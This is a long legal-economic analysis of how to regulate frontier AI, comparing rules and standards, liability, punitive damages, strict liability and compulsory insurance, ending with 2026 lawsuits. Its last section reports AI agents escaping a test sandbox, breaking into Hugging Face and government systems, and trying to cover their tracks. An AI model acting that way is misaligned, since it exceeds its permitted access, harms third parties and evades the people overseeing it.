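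A small error in advice would be enough to change the result. When advice is accurate, the standard is better by $9.75 million over five years, or $1.95 million a year. If mistaken advice raised the yearly chance of the $100 billion harm by one in 51,000, the rule would be as good. But developers who are unsure what the law requires may take too much care instead of too little, which would make the standard look better on safety and worse on cost.

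Kaplow's basic comparison also assumes that the drafter and the judge would give the law the same content, so that only the timing differs. With AI, this may be the assumption most likely to fail. A drafter might choose an evaluation that misses the dangerous capability. If the rule in the third row had only an even chance of requiring something useful, its expected benefit would fall from $50 million to $25 million, almost exactly what it costs. If it also drew developers' attention away from a better test, it could do harm. A judge deciding years later would know which danger had turned out to be real, but too late to protect the people it had harmed.

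Finally, the cost of drafting one rule can be spread over 200 decisions only if the decisions are alike. Some releases are minor updates to an already public model, while others add the ability to run code or control laboratory equipment. If the 200 fell into ten groups and each group needed its own $20 million of research, drafting would cost $200 million, far more than the rule would save. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as the same decision. Rules on guarding model weights, reporting incidents and keeping records probably cover much more uniform conduct than rules on which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

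### Laws that go out of date

The economic analysis of this choice began earlier, with Ehrlich and Richard Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). According to Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Ehrlich and Posner argued that a legislature should choose the form with the lowest total cost, and they expected rules mainly where conduct was homogeneous. They also thought that a changing environment would force lawmakers to revise the law more often, and that detailed rules were more likely to become outdated.

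Diver's 1983 article on precision added the harm done when a law's words fit its purpose badly. Its lawmaker weighs how far people will comply, how many cases the rule will wrongly catch or miss, and the costs of writing and applying it. This corrects for the assumption that the drafter and the judge reach the same content. A threshold based on computing power that catches harmless models imposes delay and expense on their developers, while one that misses a dangerous model may lead to deaths. If missing a dangerous model is much worse, lawmakers might rationally accept a blunt rule that catches too many models, even though it would look inefficient judged only by its average fit.

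Fon and Parisi put frequency and change into one model. In a simplified form, lawmakers choose how specific to make a law, *s*, so as to maximise

N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

Here N is the number of times the law applies, V is its value each time, F is the cost of drafting it, C is the cost of each adjudication and ω is the rate at which the law goes out of date. More detail makes the law more valuable and cheaper to adjudicate, with diminishing returns, but also more expensive to draft. Lawmakers should keep adding detail until the cost of drafting the next piece equals its benefits over all N applications.

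If N rises and nothing else changes, the best law is more specific, which agrees with Kaplow. If ω rises, detail loses its value faster and the best law is more open. When both rise, the result depends on how much each rises. The paper describes this as the likely situation in a "booming area of the law", which seems a fair description of frontier AI. The theory therefore gives no general answer about AI.

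The model is also hard to apply to rare catastrophes because the same N, often described as the volume of litigation, multiplies both the value of the law to the people it guides and the cost of adjudicating it. This matters little in most areas of law, since more activity usually brings more disputes. But in the example above, developers make 200 decisions and the expected number of court cases is 0.05. If N is the number of cases, the model favours a vague law. If N is the number of decisions for the value of guidance and the number of cases for the cost of adjudication, a detailed law can still be worth its cost because it guides so many decisions.

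The paper also considers how hard a law is to amend, with European civil codes in mind, where changing one article often means changing several others. It argues that laws that are harder to amend should be less specific. For AI, this would favour putting detail into regulations that an agency can revise and keeping the statute fairly general. In the third row of the worked example, the rule would still be the cheaper form if it needed updating at the start of each of the last four years, as long as each update cost less than about $6.3 million.

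To test the model, Fon and Parisi counted the provisions that different civil codes devote to each subject and treated a higher count as a sign of more specific law.

| Code | Torts | Contracts and sales | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 1804 | 5 | 387 | 194 |
| Italian, 1865 | 5 | 275 | 278 |
| German, 1900 | 30 | 273 | 442 |
| Israeli draft, 2004 | 54 | 385 | 232 |
| European draft, 2004 | 62 | 267 | not covered |

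The French code had 77 times as many provisions on contracts and sales as on torts. Much older law, such as Justinian's code of 533, had regulated accidents in great detail, with a separate action for each kind of wrong. The authors argue that the industrial revolution made such detail obsolete, so drafters used a few broad principles instead. They also argue that detail returned in the drafts of 2004 because the kinds of accidents had become more stable. They similarly attribute the French code's short treatment of property to the upheaval that followed the end of feudalism.

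The counts agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The authors call their historical evidence anecdotal, and they chose their explanations after seeing the numbers. A code can also have few provisions because each one is long, or because its drafters saw no need to depart from an older text. The dates are a problem for their account of torts, since France had barely begun to industrialise in 1804.

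Even if this account of French tort law is right, it is less encouraging for AI than it seems. The five articles on torts worked as a general law of accidents because French courts heard an enormous number of accident cases, many from factories and railways, and built a detailed body of law on the articles. Drafters who leave a law open because the technology is changing rely on later decisions to fill it in, and rare catastrophes would lead to few such decisions.

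### What regulators can learn by waiting

In the models so far, lawmakers or courts can buy information about precautions. But firms often know things about their own costs that nobody else can find out. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, show that this can be a reason to prefer standards even if research costs nothing.

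The main example is the amount of capital that banks must hold to protect the financial system. More capital makes everyone safer, but it is cheap for some banks and expensive for others, and only the banks know their own costs. A regulator that sets a rule has to guess those costs. Under a standard, the regulator announces a general duty of care, watches how much capital the banks choose and then fixes a requirement for all of them. If most banks quickly raise their capital, the regulator can infer that the cost is low and demand more. Because the regulator learns from the banks' choices rather than from accidents or lawsuits, it can learn even when catastrophes are rare.

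Setting the final requirement after firms have already taken precautions has two disadvantages. Some firms will do more than the requirement and waste money, while others will do less and have to pay again to catch up. And a firm that is large relative to its industry may deliberately do little, so that the regulator will conclude that precautions are expensive and ask for less.

The second problem can be severe if changes are expensive to make afterwards. Suppose a single firm could take a precaution worth $75 million to the rest of society. The precaution costs the firm $10 million if its costs are low and $100 million if they are high, and adding it later costs an extra $70 million. (The proportions come from the paper's own illustration.) If the firm does nothing at first, a regulator that suspects its costs are low would have to impose a cost of $80 million for a benefit of $75 million.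 A regulator that weighs costs against benefits will therefore leave the firm alone, and the firm, predicting this, does nothing. A rule announced in advance could have secured the precaution for $10 million, provided the regulator really would enforce it.

Standards do better when changes are cheaper. Kotowski and colleagues find that if reversing the precaution cost $20 million, one possible outcome is that the firm takes the precaution at first and the regulator then sets a lenient requirement. The firm keeps the precaution if its costs are low and pays the $20 million to stop if they are high, which is what a well-informed regulator would want. With many small firms, none can sway the regulator, and the rule loses the special advantage it had when changes were very expensive.

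Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so their industry is closer to the case of a single bank than to the case of a thousand banks. A developer that kept its security budget low could make strong security look unaffordable. Some of its decisions are also much easier to correct than others. It can add a filter or run another evaluation in a few weeks, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. On this theory, the case for rules is stronger for irreversible steps, and the case for standards is stronger for the rest. The paper suggests that a regulator might combine the two, for instance by first banning the lowest level of care and later choosing between the others.

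The theory requires the regulator to know how much the precautions are worth, which the authors admit may be a formidable requirement in practice. This is already hard for bank capital. The value of a precaution against an AI disaster that has never happened may be even less certain than the developer's costs, and watching what developers do would reveal little about that value.

### Whether lawmakers could do the sums

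Eric Posner thinks missing data is only part of the difficulty. To choose between a rule and a standard by Kaplow's method, a legislature needs to know the cost of drafting, the price of legal advice, the number of accidents with and without that advice, and more. It could hold hearings, but those cost money too, so it should first decide whether they are worth holding. That decision also requires information, and the regress never ends. The legislature could instead rely on what it already knows, but Posner asks why it would then know enough to choose between the two forms and too little to write the rule itself.

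He finds that lawmakers do nothing like this in practice. Legislatures mostly copy earlier law, including foreign statutes. Courts tend to state a rule when they have decided cases with a recurring set of facts consistently, and a standard when the cases are few or inconsistent. If that pattern holds, judges facing their first cases on frontier AI would probably announce a standard, regardless of which is more efficient.

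His challenge has a partial answer in the case of AI, because it is much easier to know how often a question will come up than to know its answer. A legislature can be fairly confident that developers will make hundreds of release decisions, even if it has no idea which evaluation they should run. The legislature could also see, without precise figures, that rules are better suited to uniform conduct, such as reporting incidents, than to judgments about new capabilities.

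But the objection is hard to answer for the largest number in the example. The third row of the table depends on a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of a disaster that has never happened. Nobody can measure that reduction, and a legislator who favoured either form could choose a figure to support it. Kaplow's model is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about. Once the possible harm reaches $100 billion, the costs of drafting and litigation matter far less than whether a clear rule would make developers more careful than a vague duty would.

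## Deterrence by a standard no court has yet applied

A duty of care can influence AI developers before any court has applied it to one. A company that releases a model this year may take precautions now because a judge in 2032 could fault it for lacking a safeguard that its competitors also lacked, as the court did with the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*.

A standard no court has yet applied can deter a company only if the company recognises the danger and expects that victims could trace the harm to it and sue. The company must also own enough for the damages to hurt and have a rough idea of which precautions a judge would look for. Its managers must care about a judgment that may arrive after they have left. Precedent would clarify the precautions but does little for the other conditions. Slow litigation can even strengthen deterrence, since, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, companies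 dread years in court followed by a settlement.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell's work is the usual starting point for asking whether fear of liability is enough to deter harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with direct regulation of precautions on four factors: how much private parties know about the risk compared with the authorities, whether those parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation.

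A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains why it matters who knows how much harm a firm could do. Shavell supposes that some firms could do much more harm than others, and that each firm knows its own potential harm while the regulator knows only the distribution across firms. The regulator has to set one requirement for all firms, so it does best to require the precautions that suit a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm adjusts its precautions to the harm it might have to pay for.

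AI developers know things that a regulator would struggle to learn, such as what their internal tests found and which shortcuts their engineers took, but they know much less about how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Sometimes they do not know what their models are doing. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

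Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms do not. Firms that underestimate the danger will take too little care under liability, and a requirement can correct the mistake. An intelligence agency, for instance, might know of a foreign plan to steal model weights. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a related problem that resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. If several companies misjudge their models' safety in different directions, the most optimistic one will be the keenest to release, and the threat of damages will do little to deter it.

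A company's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. If a model broke out of a company's test environment and left records behind, investigators could probably trace it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who loses their savings because a criminal used a model to steal their bank password, and who may never learn that AI was involved. They add that the companies that adapt a model or carry its traffic make it harder to determine who caused the harm. A terrorist who got help from a chatbot might leave equally little evidence. The worst imaginable disasters might leave no working court in which to sue.

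Liability is cheaper to run than regulation because courts spend nothing if nothing goes wrong, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year. For this reason, according to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994), tort suits may be better for controlling events of very low probability, whereas regulation is better when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An AI catastrophe would have both features. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, so liability would save little compared with the stakes. An agency costing $100 million a year would cover its cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.002 percentage points.

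### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. (The figures are invented.) A $2 billion precaution would remove that chance, preventing $5 billion in expected damage. It easily passes the Hand formula, so a court would probably find the developer negligent for omitting it. But the developer cannot lose more than the $500 billion it has. The precaution reduces its expected loss by at most a thousandth of that, or $0.5 billion, so the developer does not take it.

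In Shavell's notation, society wants a firm to choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. The firm instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues, y is what the firm owns, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. In the example, q is 1. If victims had only a one-in-four chance of tracing the disaster to the developer, its gain from the precaution would drop to $125 million. Even with a suit certain, the developer would have to be worth $2 trillion before the precaution paid for itself.

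More precedent would not change the developer's decision in this example. Suppose that a year earlier the highest court in its state had ruled that leaving out this precaution was negligent. The developer would be sure of losing the case if the harm occurred, but it would still have only $500 billion to lose and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing it. Inability to pay is therefore a separate problem from a lack of case law.

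Richard Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophic injuries in general. He argues that the worse an injury is, the more likely deterrence is to fail, because the injurer cannot pay for all the harm. In his example, lawsuits prevent 99 per cent of building collapses, while criminal punishment prevents only 10 per cent of drug offences. The few remaining collapses could still do more harm than all the remaining drug offences, which would justify a building code if it cost less than the harm it prevented. He also notes that the best penalty for creating a risk is normally lighter than the best penalty for causing an injury. If an official could reliably spot the missing precaution before release, a $3 billion fine would persuade the developer to take it, and the developer could afford the fine.

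Damages are the only incentive in the example. Managers might buy the precaution anyway because they fear prison, public disgrace or the disaster itself. These motives may well be strong, but they depend little on whether the law of negligence is clear.

Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is best when liability gives firms somewhat weak incentives. The regulator can then require less than it would if it were acting alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the minimum. But if the chance of a suit is low enough, or the firm's assets are small enough relative to the harm, liability adds nothing to the regulator's requirement. A frontier developer could be in both positions at once. It can pay for a stolen customer database, so liability gives it a reason to exceed the regulator's minimum in protecting that data, but it could not pay for a $5 trillion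 disaster.

### Too much care or too little

A company that can pay damages may still respond badly to a vague duty. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) found that a firm that has to act before it knows what standard a court will apply might take too little care or too much.

Let x now stand for how risky the firm's conduct is, L(x) for the expected harm to others, and F(x) for the chance that a court will find the conduct unlawful. If a court makes a careless firm pay for all the harm, then at x\*, the level of risk that is best for society, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is proportional to

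[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise as conduct becomes riskier. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the firm expects other people to bear, because the court may let it off. The part after it is the extra chance of having to pay for everything. If the whole expression is positive, the firm takes too little care, and if it is negative, the firm takes too much.

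In an invented example, a developer can test a model for up to nine months at $10 million a month. The table shows its expected costs if lawyers can predict fairly well what a court would demand, and if they can hardly predict it at all. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with the chance of liability in brackets.

| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, predictable court | Developer's cost, unpredictable court |
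|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 50 (50%) |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 70 (80%) | 52.5 (45%) |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 63 (10%) | 72 (40%) |
| 9 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 90 (0%) | 97 (35%) |

Three months of testing is best for society. With a fairly predictable court, the developer tests for six, because the extra three months cost $30 million and save $37 million in expected damages, mostly by making a finding of negligence unlikely. With an unpredictable court, it does not test. Three months of testing would halve the expected harm, but the court might well find the developer negligent even if it tested, or excuse it even if it did not. Testing would therefore reduce its expected damages by only $27.5 million, which is less than the testing would cost.

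Before the first rulings on frontier models, developers are probably closer to the last column. There is another reason to expect developers to take too little care against catastrophes. A larger expected harm normally makes firms more cautious, because they have more to lose if they fall short of the legal standard. Once the harm exceeds what the firm owns, a larger harm no longer gives the firm more to lose, and others bear a growing share of it. Developers are therefore more likely to be overcautious about harms they can afford to pay for, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a more recent law journal article, also links lower uncertainty with more compliant behaviour, and warns that legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time.

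Liability can also make firms too cautious. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make errors, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages firms from starting useful projects. They suggest setting safety standards in advance and letting firms that meet them pay reduced damages or none. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that this protection would remove firms' reason to do more than the standards require, which could be a serious loss while safety methods are still so new.

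Calfee and Craswell's analysis also implies that clear precedent can lead a developer to take a precaution even when it could not pay for the full harm. Suppose the $2 billion precaution cuts the chance of the $5 trillion disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. If precedent made it clear that omitting the precaution was negligent, and that a developer that took it owed nothing, taking it would also free the developer from liability for the remaining 0.4 per cent risk. The expected saving would be 0.5 per cent of the $500 billion the developer could pay, or $2.5 billion, so it would take the precaution. If it thought a court had only an even chance of finding the omission negligent, the expected saving would fall to $1.25 billion and it would decline.

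This depends on how courts treat causation. If a court could tell which disasters the precaution would have prevented, and made the company pay only for those, the saving would fall back to $0.5 billion even with a clear precedent. According to Calfee and Craswell, courts often make a negligent firm pay only for the extra harm when they can identify it, but sometimes make it pay for all the harm when the harm is a matter of probability.

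### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts charge developers for a possible catastrophe before it happens, because a company may be unable to pay for one afterwards. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation. If a developer's conduct caused a modest injury and also created a risk of harm too large for anyone to insure, the court hearing the injury case would charge the developer for that larger risk as well. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would drop that requirement here.

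In the original example, the developer avoids paying $4.5 trillion of a $5 trillion loss. At one chance in 1,000, the unpaid part has an expected cost of $4.5 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also brings a 5 per cent chance of a smaller accident that does $200 million of damage. To recover the $4.5 billion on average, a court would have to add $90 billion to the compensation for the smaller accident ($4.5 billion ÷ 0.05). The developer could pay that, and avoiding both accidents would now save it about $5 billion on average, so it would buy the precaution.

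The proposal is clever because it relies on accidents that leave the developer solvent and the courts functioning. It works only if such accidents are much more common than the catastrophe. If the chance of a smaller accident were 0.5 per cent, the award would have to be $900 billion, which the developer does not have. The same precautions must also prevent both kinds of event. A company that found a way to prevent only the smaller accidents, or to hide them, would avoid the damages without making the catastrophe less likely.

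Someone would also have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure. A jury would hear far more evidence about a particular model than a legislature could, but it would have no past catastrophes on which to base an estimate. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) adds that the usual method of dividing the harm by the chance of punishment often fails to give the best penalty. If the developer is already too careful about small accidents, a large multiplier could make that excess caution worse.

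The US Constitution is probably the hardest obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 450 times. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, but Weil's damages would be for a risk to almost everybody. A statute authorising them might help, since a court could then see them as the price the legislature set for a risk, but a developer would still have good grounds to appeal.

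### Strict liability

Another proposal, strict liability, avoids the question of what reasonable care means by making people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities such as storing explosives in a town. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants courts to treat advanced AI the same way. He argues that safeguards on models capable of hacking will always be imperfect, so some danger remains even when everybody takes care. Judges and juries would no longer have to study cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at the firm Carter Ledyard, raises the same doubt about negligence in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which concerns AI agents that harm third parties.

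Strict liability would solve the problem in the table. A developer that always paid for the harm it caused would face the same costs as society and would test for three months, even if no one could predict what testing a court would consider reasonable. Richard Posner adds that strict liability also makes the firm consider whether the activity is worth doing at all, which the firm usually has the best information to judge.

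The existing doctrine may not cover AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues list the factors courts consider, including the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Only a few companies build frontier models, which favours strict liability. But courts are reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities, and they typically do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable under this doctrine once a dangerous object has left its control. A developer might therefore be strictly liable if a model escapes during testing but not for what happens after it publishes the weights. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical harm, not data theft or financial loss, though he thinks courts could stretch it or state legislatures could act.

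His leading example is also awkward for his case. He describes the Hugging Face breach as the result of testing an advanced model with few safeguards. If that is right, better safeguards might have prevented it, and ordinary negligence law could deal with it. Strict liability matters more when the developer took every precaution anyone could have suggested and the model still caused harm.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors object that strict liability may discourage valuable work, because a developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Strict liability also does not help with disasters the company cannot pay for. The developer worth $500 billion still saves only $0.5 billion by buying the precaution. Where the precaution cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, strict liability could even give the developer less reason to take it than a clear negligence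 precedent would, because the developer stays liable for the remaining 0.4 per cent. Porcaro would let victims recover the whole loss from either the model's user or the company that hosts it, which would sometimes bring in a richer defendant. He acknowledges that his proposal will not reassure people who fear human extinction.

### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

A legislature could instead make developers insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. In theory, an insurer covering the $4.5 trillion shortfall at a one-in-1,000 risk would charge at least $4.5 billion. It might waive that charge if the developer bought the $2 billion precaution, which would give the developer a reason to buy it. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, has published an argument that insurers could replace regulators because they can set safety standards and monitor compliance.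 Managers may also respond more reliably to a premium due this year than to a lawsuit that may never come.

But no insurer could pay $4.5 trillion, and insurers usually insist on a cap. If the developer could find only $100 billion of extra cover, a fair premium would be $100 million, and the developer's total gain from the precaution would rise from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion. Insurers would also have to judge the risk of an unprecedented event. If they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they will charge both the same, and Richard Posner warns that insurance will then make companies less careful.

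The US Congress faced this difficulty with nuclear power. In 1957, private insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for a reactor, and companies were unwilling to build plants while larger claims could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total. It later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. Reactor owners now buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every owner must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, after which the companies' liability ends and Congress decides whether to provide more. After a sufficiently serious accident, the owner also gives up the defence that it took reasonable care, so victims need not prove negligence.

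The arrangement gives victims a quicker route to compensation, and each owner has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. But it also makes owners judgment-proof by law for harm above the $16 billion cap, which is about a tenth of what TEPCO's shareholders claimed after Fukushima. The Supreme Court upheld the use of a cap in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, accepting that Congress could limit liability to encourage the industry.

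A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised $50 billion, they would raise $250 billion, or 5 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. The four that had not caused the disaster would lose $200 billion between them, so if its probability were 1 in 1,000, they would pay at most $0.2 billion to make the fifth take its precaution. Even with the $0.5 billion the fifth would save, the total is well short of the $2 billion the precaution costs. Congress did not rely on this kind of pressure alone for reactor safety. An owner also needed a federal licence to build and run a plant, and federal officials could order the plant to shut down.

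## Near misses and the lawsuits that followed the 2026 AI intrusions

Catastrophes may be too rare for courts to rule on, but smaller failures with the same causes might be common enough. A near miss is a dangerous failure that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't. If an AI system breaks out of a test and does only modest damage, someone can still sue, and a judge may have to decide what its developer should have done to contain it. AI agents broke into several real computer systems in 2026, so courts may soon face that question.

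### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a "sandbox", an environment that should have had no connection to the outside world. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. About 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days after the attack.

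Earlier, in June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to the same complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Florida's attorney general says that agents broke into an Australian government health care system. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

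Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

The known harm, which consists of stolen credentials, exposed data and cleanup costs, seems modest. The number of incidents is more worrying. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

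### The harms that already reach court

So far, the AI harms that reach court most often come from chatbot conversations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his exchanges with ChatGPT. They alleged defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence and unfair business practices (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Citing OpenAI's own records, they also alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence.

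Other plaintiffs have sued over different harms. In April 2026, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A business owner has sued over bad legal guidance. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

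These cases have an identifiable victim and a written record of what the chatbot told the user. Because millions of people use chatbots, even an unusual kind of injury will happen repeatedly.

Even frequent harm does not guarantee a precedent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked with a chatbot that imitated a television character. In May 2025, the federal trial judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product whose maker could be liable for design defects. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several similar ones, so an appeals court will probably never review that ruling.

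A judgment in a chatbot case might still help courts decide intrusion cases if it settled how a company must respond to warnings from its own monitoring. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems kept flagging their son's messages while the conversations went on. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The dangers are very different, but a court could apply much the same reasoning to a company that collects evidence of danger and doesn't act on it.

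### Florida's request to stop development

Florida was already suing OpenAI when most of the intrusions came to light. On 1 June 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a complaint against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and breaches of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The case mostly concerned harm to children and ChatGPT's alleged help to a gunman at Florida State University.

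On 28 September, Uthmeier added a request for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before trial. He asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). WUFT's *Florida attorney general seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and the Australian intrusion.

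Courts usually grant emergency orders only to prevent harm that money could not repair. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing this Act need only show that it is substantially likely to win, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. If the court accepted this, Florida could restrain a dangerous activity without first proving that a disaster was close, which is hard to do for a disaster that has never happened.

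This request could also produce an appellate ruling years before a trial would. Either side can appeal at once if a Florida judge grants or refuses a temporary injunction, and a published opinion from the appeals court would guide trial judges across the state. But that opinion might not address what a careful developer should do. The court could rule for the state because OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety. It could rule for OpenAI because a Florida judge should not control what a company trains in California, or because the company had already paused training its most capable models.

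Even if the state won, someone would have to decide what the independent approver should check. The judge would in effect be creating a licensing system for one company, with no statute specifying how safe a model must be.

### The nonprofit's suit

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

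Under the computer crime law, only the owner or lessee of the computers can bring a civil suit, and LASST was neither. It relies instead on California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices if they lost money or property as a result. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack.

This theory has some support in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. LASST would probably fail in federal court, because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024. Even in California, OpenAI could reply that teaching the public about dangerous technology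 is what a group like LASST does anyway.

LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, and a company that did not know its agents had escaped may not have "knowingly" entered anyone's computers. A judge could therefore decide the case on standing, or on what OpenAI knew, without considering how secure a sandbox ought to be.

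Hugging Face itself would have no such trouble with standing. But Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so the companies may well prefer to settle any claim privately.

LASST can point to an actual intrusion, whereas a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed that it was safe could only predict harm. According to his essay in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, an argument that is much less convincing after a near miss.

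### California's suit

California's own case seems the most likely to produce a useful decision. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community rather than to one person. In his complaint, he describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoena as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

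Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models for testing, assured the public that it kept those tests under strict control, and broke its own internal policies. He wants an injunction, an order making the defendants give up profits from the misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each for every violation.

If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can also count individual communications as violations, as they did in a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in that case. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards could therefore be worth far more than his claim about the escapes.

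The nuisance claim matters more for the law of care. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To rule on this argument, a judge would have to weigh the danger against the benefits, as under the Hand formula, and could consider harm that has not yet happened. The state also doesn't need an injured person willing to sue.

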